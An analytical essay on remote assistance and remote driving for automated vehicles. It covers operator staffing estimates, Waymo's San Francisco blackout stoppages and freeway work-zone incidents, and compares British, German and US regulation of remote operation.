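In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) used the call-center model to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. He assumed 25.3 million vehicles on the road at the daytime peak and five minutes per request. He based the frequency of requests on Waymo's 2018 test reports, in which the software disengaged about once every 397 hours.

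The answer was 19,072 operators, including a night shift and people on their days off. About 5,600 would be on duty at the daytime peak, or one for every 4,500 vehicles. The result depends heavily on how often cars request help. The country would need about 724,000 operators if each vehicle made one request every ten hours, and 7.2 million if each made one an hour.

The standard of service has much less effect on the number of operators needed. Goodall found that tightening the permitted failure rate from 1 in 100 per hour to 1 in a billion required only 6.3 percent more operators. When millions of cars need help at random times, their busy and quiet moments largely cancel out, so a small reserve of operators is enough.

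A blackout removes that advantage because it prompts many cars to ask for help at the same time. Goodall tested the model on an emergency in which people fleeing a terrorist attack added a million vehicles to the peak hour. During the night shift, 57 percent of requests had to wait, for an average of 8 seconds. But he assumed that each vehicle would still ask only once every 397 hours. A car that meets a dark signal every 30 seconds and asks for help at one in ten would ask almost 5,000 times as often.

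Goodall (2024) later described such a case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. He estimated that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If a citywide lockdown left all of them needing a remote driver, there would be almost eight vehicles for every operator he had calculated for the whole country, and most of those operators would be off duty.

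Hiring enough remote staff to handle a blackout would be expensive. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models remote support centers that receive requests in large batches. The batches come from cars that send several people simulations of what may lie ahead, so that the answers are ready before the cars get there. In the model, the number of staff grows in proportion to batch size. If a company staffed for a blackout this way, most of its agents would sit idle on an ordinary day.

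It is more efficient to avoid the requests. By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet. One person can then send hundreds of cars the information that each would otherwise have requested separately. Waymo also told the city that it now sorts operational problems by priority. That should help when robotaxis block other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS noticed in pictures of the outage. Staff who deal with each car separately may help the one at the back while the one at the front still cannot move.

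Koopman called the breakdown an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software in Fortune (2025). He is largely right, since Waymo had known since noon that traffic signals were dark and kept accepting riders until almost 6 p.m. But engineers had also designed the cars to wait for an answer however long it took, and managers could not have changed that in an afternoon unless they had another way to release the cars.

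The outage renewed calls for stricter regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). When Waymo applied to expand its service in California, San Diego's transit operator objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo about its procedures for major disruptions and approved the expansion in August. Staff treated the objection as outside their review, which covered only Waymo's passenger safety plan, so their approval is weak evidence that the cars would handle another blackout well.

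### When stopping is not safe

The minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a vehicle becomes less dangerous when it stops. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) object in *When Stopping Fails* that this assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

Their evidence consists of publicly reported incidents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as intended but partly obstructed traffic, in one case on a ramp. Vehicles stopped in such places can also block other drivers' view of the road ahead. The San Francisco transit agency has reported robotaxis standing in front of buses and streetcars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a city supervisor saw the same happen to buses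 and fire trucks during the blackout.

These incidents show that a stopped vehicle can harm people outside its view, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance several blocks away. They don't establish how often stopping causes harm.

Tandon and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles learn to follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and other authorities, with remote guidance as a further aid. In San Francisco, more remote guidance would have helped only if someone had been free to give it. An officer at the intersection could have waved a stopped car through without waiting for remote staff, but the car would have had to recognize a real officer and interpret the gesture correctly.

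### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also kept going when they should have held back. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic back from a hazard, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

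On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide but kept testing with people behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, including how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

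Waymo had already tried to correct this problem once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

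The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The recall cites eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Neither the July recall report nor the accounts of the November incidents published by the California authorities and Waymo state whether any of the cars requested help from a remote assistant before entering a closure. These sources therefore don't establish that assistants approved the maneuvers, or that the cars never requested help. Waymo's explanation does make a request unlikely in some cases, because a car has no reason to request help with a construction zone it has not recognized.

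The July report mentions remote staff only as part of the remedy, which was to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. Remote staff could then help get the car out, but too late to keep it away from workers. Requesting help before the car enters the zone is difficult at freeway speed. At 65 mph, a car travels about 580 meters in the 20 seconds an answer might take, so it would have to detect the closure from far away or slow down while it waited.

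### When a car should ask

Asking too often left cars standing in San Francisco, and asking too seldom may have let others into closed lanes. A request is worth sending if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm of waiting:

(chance of a mistake alone − chance of a mistake with help) × harm of a mistake > harm per second of waiting × length of the wait

Suppose a car would make a mistake at 1 in 1,000 dark signals on its own and at 1 in 5,000 with remote help, and that each second of waiting does a hundred-thousandth as much harm as a mistake. Asking for help is then worthwhile if the answer takes less than 80 seconds. The car should ask on an ordinary evening, but not when there is a two-minute queue for remote staff. The limit should be lower than 80 seconds, because each request also lengthens the wait for other cars.

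Waymo could therefore send its cars the length of the queue for remote staff. When the queue is too long, the cars could cross a dark signal without help, as they would a four-way stop. This would be a bad rule for a stopped school bus, where a mistake could kill a child and waiting does very little harm.

The formula is less useful on the freeway because it depends on the car accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong. Waymo could have its cars request help at every set of cones, regardless of their confidence. If they encountered cones twice in each of their 500,000 weekly trips, they would send about 1.7 requests a second, nearly half of what 70 agents could answer at 20 seconds per request. That would leave much less spare capacity for the next blackout.

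Driving into a closure is more dangerous each time it happens than waiting at a dark signal, because a car at speed in a work zone could kill someone on foot. A car waiting at a signal mostly delays other people, unless an ambulance is behind it. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 incidents of October and November, but that is too few to be reassuring, since it is consistent with a collision risk as high as about 1 in 4 per incident.

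When a car is unsure whether a freeway lane is open, it should slow down and keep out of that lane before requesting remote help. Remote staff can do more by acting before the car arrives. The Phoenix closures were planned, so one person could have marked them for the whole fleet, as Waymo now does with blackouts. Nobody could have marked the traffic break on Interstate 280 in advance, but the car only had to stay behind the patrol cars, which it could do without an answer from a remote assistant.

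## British, German and American rules on remote driving

The three systems differ over who has to produce evidence about safety and who bears the risk until that evidence exists. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways only after several had driven into closed lanes. Germany requires companies to show that their remote driving is safe before they use it on public roads, and the Law Commission recommended the same for Britain.

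### A gap in British law

In 2022 the British government asked the Law Commission whether a person outside a vehicle could lawfully drive it on a public road. The Law Commission writes on its project page that the law neither prohibited nor expressly allowed remote driving.

Much of the doubt came from two regulations that assume the driver is in the vehicle. One requires the driver to have proper control and a full view of the road ahead. The other forbids leaving a vehicle with its engine running unless a licensed driver is attending it. It was unclear whether a screen gives a full view, or whether a driver in a distant office is attending the car. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders pointed out that a remote driver who saw someone tampering with the car could do little except drive off.

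The uncertainty held back cautious companies more than reckless ones. Some insurers turned down trials because they could not tell whether the trials were legal. But a company willing to take the risk could have opened a remote driving center without a license or inspection, as long as its vehicles were not obviously dangerous. The Law Commission found that if the link failed and somebody died, the driver could be prosecuted for causing death by dangerous driving. Employers mostly faced minor offenses, such as using a vehicle in a dangerous condition, with a maximum fine of £2,500.

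### Forty-one responses

The Law Commission published an issues paper in June 2022 and received 41 responses, about a quarter of them from vehicle makers, developers and other technology companies. Respondents broadly agreed that Britain should license companies that drive vehicles remotely and should ban remote driving from abroad, at least at first. They disagreed about whether remote driving could be safe enough to license.

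DAC Beachcroft, the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research all opposed remote driving of cars without automation, though the insurers and Thatcham would accept it for automated vehicles in limited domains. Many respondents told the Law Commission that this distinction matters because only some kind of automated driving system (ADS) can take over if the link fails. The British Motorcyclists Federation added that a vehicle people could drive remotely on every type of road would have to be almost fully autonomous.

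The concern about lost connections is valid, but the danger depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. Vay has since provided too few rides in Las Vegas to prove its service safe, but those rides make a blanket verdict on remote driving harder to defend.

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) questioned even the use that the insurers would accept. They wrote that nobody should assume a remote human is a workable backup when an automated vehicle gets into difficulty. They also doubted that remote driving was feasible in busy places or on fast roads, giving the example of a driver who has to make sense of an emergency from a screen. The field trials in which remote operators needed half a minute or more to understand a stuck vehicle's situation support this concern.

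The RAC Foundation found it implausible, as things stood in 2022, that a company could make remote driving safe. The company would have to give the driver the feel of the road and prevent any lapse of concentration, under rules that an outsider could audit. The foundation did concede that safe remote driving was "probably not impossible", given the examples of drones and remote surgery.

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, thought that remote drivers could safely help an automated vehicle for a short time in special circumstances or drive a whole trip, but it wanted regulators to judge the two uses separately. They make different demands on people and their training. The evidence from Vay and Tesla supports Wayve's distinction but does not show that brief help is safer.

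Voysys, a Swedish company that makes software for remote driving, argued that direct remote control helps when a vehicle encounters a situation nobody planned for. Its customers usually start in closed areas with one remote safety driver per vehicle and then automate more of the driving. Voysys wanted companies to be able to do the same on public roads, because covering every rare case with safety drivers on board takes too long. Waymo has grown without remote driving, which suggests that direct control is not essential.

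### Permission case by case

The Commission found no clear answer to whether remote driving was safe enough for the roads, but concluded that it might be in limited circumstances. It therefore recommended banning remote driving beyond line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle, unless the company obtained a Vehicle Special Order. This is an individual exemption that the transport secretary could already grant, and had used for trials of electric scooters.

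To get an order, a company would have to submit a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a particular operation is safe. The Commission listed ten matters the safety case should cover, beginning with the network and what the vehicle does if the network fails. Several concern the office and its staff, such as the design of the workstation, health checks and rest periods. For comparison, the Commission noted that British air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break for every two hours of work. Transport for London raised the risk of fire, since staff who have to evacuate the building must also get the vehicles they are driving to a safe place.

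The Commission rejected a general rule with fixed standards because too little was known to set them. It also thought the same technology could be safe in a slow pod on a small site and unsafe in a truck on a motorway. Case-by-case decisions can account for such differences, but a company cannot know in advance how much evidence it will need, and officials may lack the expertise to challenge what it submits.

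An order could allow a company to earn money by carrying goods or delivering cars, so a service like Vay's would have been possible. Paid passenger trips were unlikely in the short term. Transport for London warned that unscrupulous companies might call a full commercial service a trial to avoid stricter rules.

The penalties were the weakest part of the plan. Without a new act of Parliament, the maximum fine for breaking the ban would be £1,000 for a car or £2,500 for a goods vehicle, and a court could not disqualify the driver. A company with an order would also risk losing it, but one that had never applied would risk little more than the fine.

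### Licenses, and drivers abroad

In the longer term, the Commission wanted Parliament to create a licensing scheme with large fines and powers to inspect control centers. A company that ran automated vehicles with nobody in charge on board would hold a single license covering both its remote drivers and its remote assistants. The Commission combined the two roles because advice is hard to distinguish from driving and many of the safety problems are the same. The company could use remote driving only if its safety case mentioned it. A company like Vay, whose vehicles cannot drive themselves, would need a different license and have to meet a high threshold.

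The scheme would also move some responsibility from the driver to the company. A remote driver would have a defense if a competent and careful driver in the same position would not have known about the problem or avoided the offense. If a sensor failed without warning, for example, the company could face sanctions instead. This is fairer to the driver and gives the company a reason to choose better sensors. An injured person would receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault.

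Some developers had considered hiring remote drivers in countries such as Estonia or Belarus, where costs might be lower. The Commission recommended refusing special orders to such operations and later making it a crime to drive on British roads from abroad. Its main reasons were practical. If a car moved as though its driver were drunk, British police could not arrange a breath test in another country before the driver sobered up. They could not inspect the control center either, and they might have to seek extradition.

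Starship and Trilvee thought licensing could solve the problem, for example by requiring the company to keep a presence in Britain or its drivers to work in a country with an extradition agreement. Such conditions would help after a crash, but they would do little to establish whether the driver had been drinking unless the company also had to test its drivers before each shift.

The proposed ban covers only driving, so it would not affect assistants such as Waymo's in the Philippines if they only advised the vehicle. This gives companies a reason to describe remote work as advice whenever they can.

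### What Britain has adopted

Parliament has since adopted part of the plan in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets the government license operators of vehicles that travel without a "user-in-charge", a person on board who might have to take over the driving. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a licensed operator will generally be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, which is much of what remote staff do for a robotaxi.

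The Act leaves the details, including the conditions that individual licenses may carry, to later regulations. It does not create the separate license that the Commission proposed for companies that drive ordinary cars remotely, so Britain still has no licensing scheme specifically for services like Vay's.

The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. In December 2025 it issued a call for evidence on several parts of the new system. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), in *Regulating the future*, count this as the fourth such call since the previous summer. The law firm Shoosmiths reports in *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road* that one topic was how to regulate remote assistance and remote driving. The Commission had tried to answer that question in its advice nearly three years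 earlier.

When the Law Commission published its advice in February 2023, the transport minister, Jesse Norman, promised to consider it carefully, according to the Commission's *Remote driving review*. The Commission's project page still lists the government's decision as pending, but the page may be out of date.

### Germany's two permits

Germany already has detailed rules on remotely driven vehicles in force. The federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) set them out in an ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on December 1, 2025 and expires on November 30, 2030. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes the ordinance as a national framework for trials.

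The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's draft *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024) begins its case for allowing remote driving with the transformation of the car industry, climate goals and jobs, rather than safety. The ordinance is therefore better understood as an attempt to keep the risk of a new business acceptable than as a way to reduce crashes.

In Germany, a company needs two permits for remote driving. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves each vehicle together with its remote driving equipment, and a state authority approves the area where the vehicle will operate. The company has to supply the evidence for both. If it meets the requirements, the authorities must grant the permits.

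For the area permit, the company has to describe the road layout, speed limits and network coverage, and mark places such as schools, hospitals and railway crossings. The state authority then checks whether a remote driver can cope there and whether remote driving would put people at considerably more risk than ordinary local traffic does. It must pay special attention to tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, where the signal may fail, and test under real conditions how the vehicle stops by itself. It can require a safety driver for a set period or forbid the company to carry passengers or goods.

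This is close to the case-by-case judgment the Law Commission wanted, but it adds minimum technical standards. Until the end of 2026, companies can also use the older route of individual exemptions, as Vay did in Hamburg.

### Limits on speed and delay

German law caps remote driving at 80 km/h (50 mph). It also limits the total delay, from the camera to the screen and from the driver's controls to the brakes or steering, to 0.2 seconds. In the Modena tests, the video delay alone took up most of that limit.

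If the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the system calculates a lower speed at which the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay continues, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26 km/h. A car whose connection stays slow therefore has to keep slowing until it is barely moving.

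The 0.2-second limit is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary. It lies between the 0.15 seconds that made little difference in one simulator experiment and the 0.3 seconds that made driving worse in another. Neither experiment shows that crashes become much more common at 0.2 seconds.

The limit is also stricter than necessary for slow driving. At 80 km/h, a car is allowed to travel 4.4 meters during the delay. A car edging past an obstacle at 5 km/h with a delay of half a second covers only 0.7 meters, but its driver would still have to slow down. A limit on the distance traveled during the delay would match the danger better and make it easier to move a stuck car at walking pace.

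At higher speeds, the speed cap matters more than the permitted delay. A car going 80 km/h needs about 87 meters to stop, assuming a 2-second reaction time and emergency braking, and the permitted delay accounts for only 5 percent of that distance. A crash at 80 km/h also involves about 25 times as much energy as one at Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h). Germany lets remote drivers go this fast because it relies on other safeguards, mainly the vehicle's ability to stop on its own.

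### The fallback and the driver

If a necessary connection fails, the vehicle must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without endangering other road users. It must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. Remote driving can resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

The ordinance explicitly permits automation less advanced than a full ADS to stop the vehicle, if the company can show that the vehicle stops safely. This is one answer to the objection that remote driving needs the technology it is supposed to replace. Showing that the vehicle stops safely will be much harder at 80 km/h in dense traffic than on a quiet street. The vehicle also needs a separate emergency braking system, and on the autobahn it must have lane-keeping assistance.

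The German ordinance addresses several common human failings. A remote driver must be at least 21, have held a license for three years and take a breath test before each shift. Monitoring equipment checks that the driver is present and attentive, and the vehicle must stop by itself if the driver leaves the seat. Nobody may drive two vehicles at once. Both the driver and the equipment must be in Germany so that German police can reach them. Lack of police access was the Law Commission's main concern about driving from abroad.

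The workstation must make up for some of what the driver loses by being outside the car. For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead, and the driver cannot turn off the street sound. The pedals and steering wheel must help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. This should help drivers judge how firmly to brake, which was the problem Vay's drivers named most often, although they still would not feel the car slow down.

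### What German operators must report

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr also requires operators to collect the kind of data that Tesla and Vay have not published. The system must number every remote drive, record its start and end, and log the delay throughout. After a crash, near miss, lost connection or fallback stop, the operator must promptly send the federal authority the data from 10 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after it. The authority can also request the records of ordinary drives, so it could calculate the number of crashes per drive.

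Each operator must also pay for or arrange an independent scientific study of how its remote driving affects road safety and the remote drivers. It must submit interim results every year and a final report three years after registering the vehicle. If it stops the study, it loses its vehicle permit.

A small operator would still drive too few miles to measure how often serious crashes happen. With 20 cars that each cover 5,000 remote miles a year, it would reach only 300,000 miles before its final report was due. Near misses and lost connections are more frequent, so they will probably provide the first useful results, especially if researchers can combine data from several operators.

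The public may not see those results. The final report goes to two federal bodies and the state authority, and the ordinance does not require anyone to publish it. The federal authority may share data with universities if the data does not identify individuals.

One clause requires the federal authority to withdraw a vehicle's permit if the authority cannot rule out danger to life or limb, a standard that no car on a public road could meet. The clause on area permits is more realistic because it covers only danger beyond the general risk of local traffic. The authority will presumably have to interpret the first clause similarly.

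### American questions without answers

In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. On February 3, 2026, the senator sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long the delay is and how often they help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

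Senator Markey's office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. That is true, but to judge safety, regulators would also need to know how often assistants give wrong answers, how long vehicles wait and what happens afterward. Starship told the Law Commission how often its staff help its delivery robots, so disclosure is at least possible.

The office also objects that half of Waymo's remote staff, those based abroad, need only a local driver's license. No other company has such a policy, although Motional exempts a few employees who cannot get a license because of a disability. A US license is a reasonable minimum for people who interpret American traffic rules, but it does not guarantee that they will interpret them correctly, since the assistant in the Austin school bus case worked in Michigan and presumably had one.

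The office more usefully suggests that standards should depend on what the vehicle can do and who is in it. A driverless car needs stricter safeguards for its remote staff than a car with a safety driver. The office wants policymakers to set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, but it proposes no figures.

Federal regulators do collect crash reports, but as the Tesla crashes showed, these do not reveal how often remote staff drive without a crash.

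California's regulators have more information and have used stronger powers, though mostly after something went wrong. Waymo reported on the San Francisco blackout using the Public Utilities Commission's definition of a stoppage, which excludes every request that staff answered quickly, including any they answered wrongly. The Department of Motor Vehicles' freeway ban puts the burden of proof on Waymo, but the department imposed the ban only after Waymo's cars had entered work zones.

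Vay's Las Vegas service would need both permits in Germany, whereas Nevada's requirements remain unclear.

### Who has to prove what

The table compares the German rules with the Law Commission's proposals, which Britain has only partly adopted, and with current practice in the United States.

| | Britain (proposed) | Germany (in force) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show that it is safe? | The company, before it removes the safety driver | The company, for each vehicle and each area | No federal standard for remote assistance. Regulators often act after an incident. |
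| What is capped? | No general limits. Each permission can set its own. | Speed at 80 km/h, delay at 0.2 seconds without slowing down, one vehicle per driver | No federal limit on the delay in remote assistance. Tesla applies its own limit of 10 mph to remote driving. |
| Where must remote drivers work? | Great Britain | Germany | Waymo, which does not use remote driving, has half of its assistants abroad. |
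| What must the company report? | A safety case. The Commission also proposed a duty to give information after an incident. | Crashes, near misses, lost connections and fallback stops, plus an independent study | Certain crashes, but not how often remote staff help |

Germany's rules are the best for finding out whether remote driving is safe, because regulators can compare the number of crashes with the number of drives. But the ordinance applies only to remote driving, so it would not have required Waymo to report the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, since the assistant did not drive the car. The Law Commission's single license would cover both remote driving and remote assistance, which makes it a better model for regulating robotaxi companies if the reporting duties also cover both.

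The German test for an area permit compares remote driving with ordinary local traffic. This comparison makes sense for Vay, whose remote drivers replace people in the driver's seat. It is less suitable for a stuck robotaxi, because the alternative is usually to leave the car where it is. An operator could meet every German requirement on speed, delay and training and still drive a car across a slope when waiting would have been safer.

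European Union rules on automated vehicles come closer to dealing with this. According to the Law Commission, they allow a remote person to ask a vehicle that has already stopped to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h (4 mph), while the ADS continues to drive. This rule limits the purpose of the move as well as its speed. Permits for remote driving could limit its purpose in a similar way, and regulators could require the operator to record before each recovery why the car could not stay where it was.
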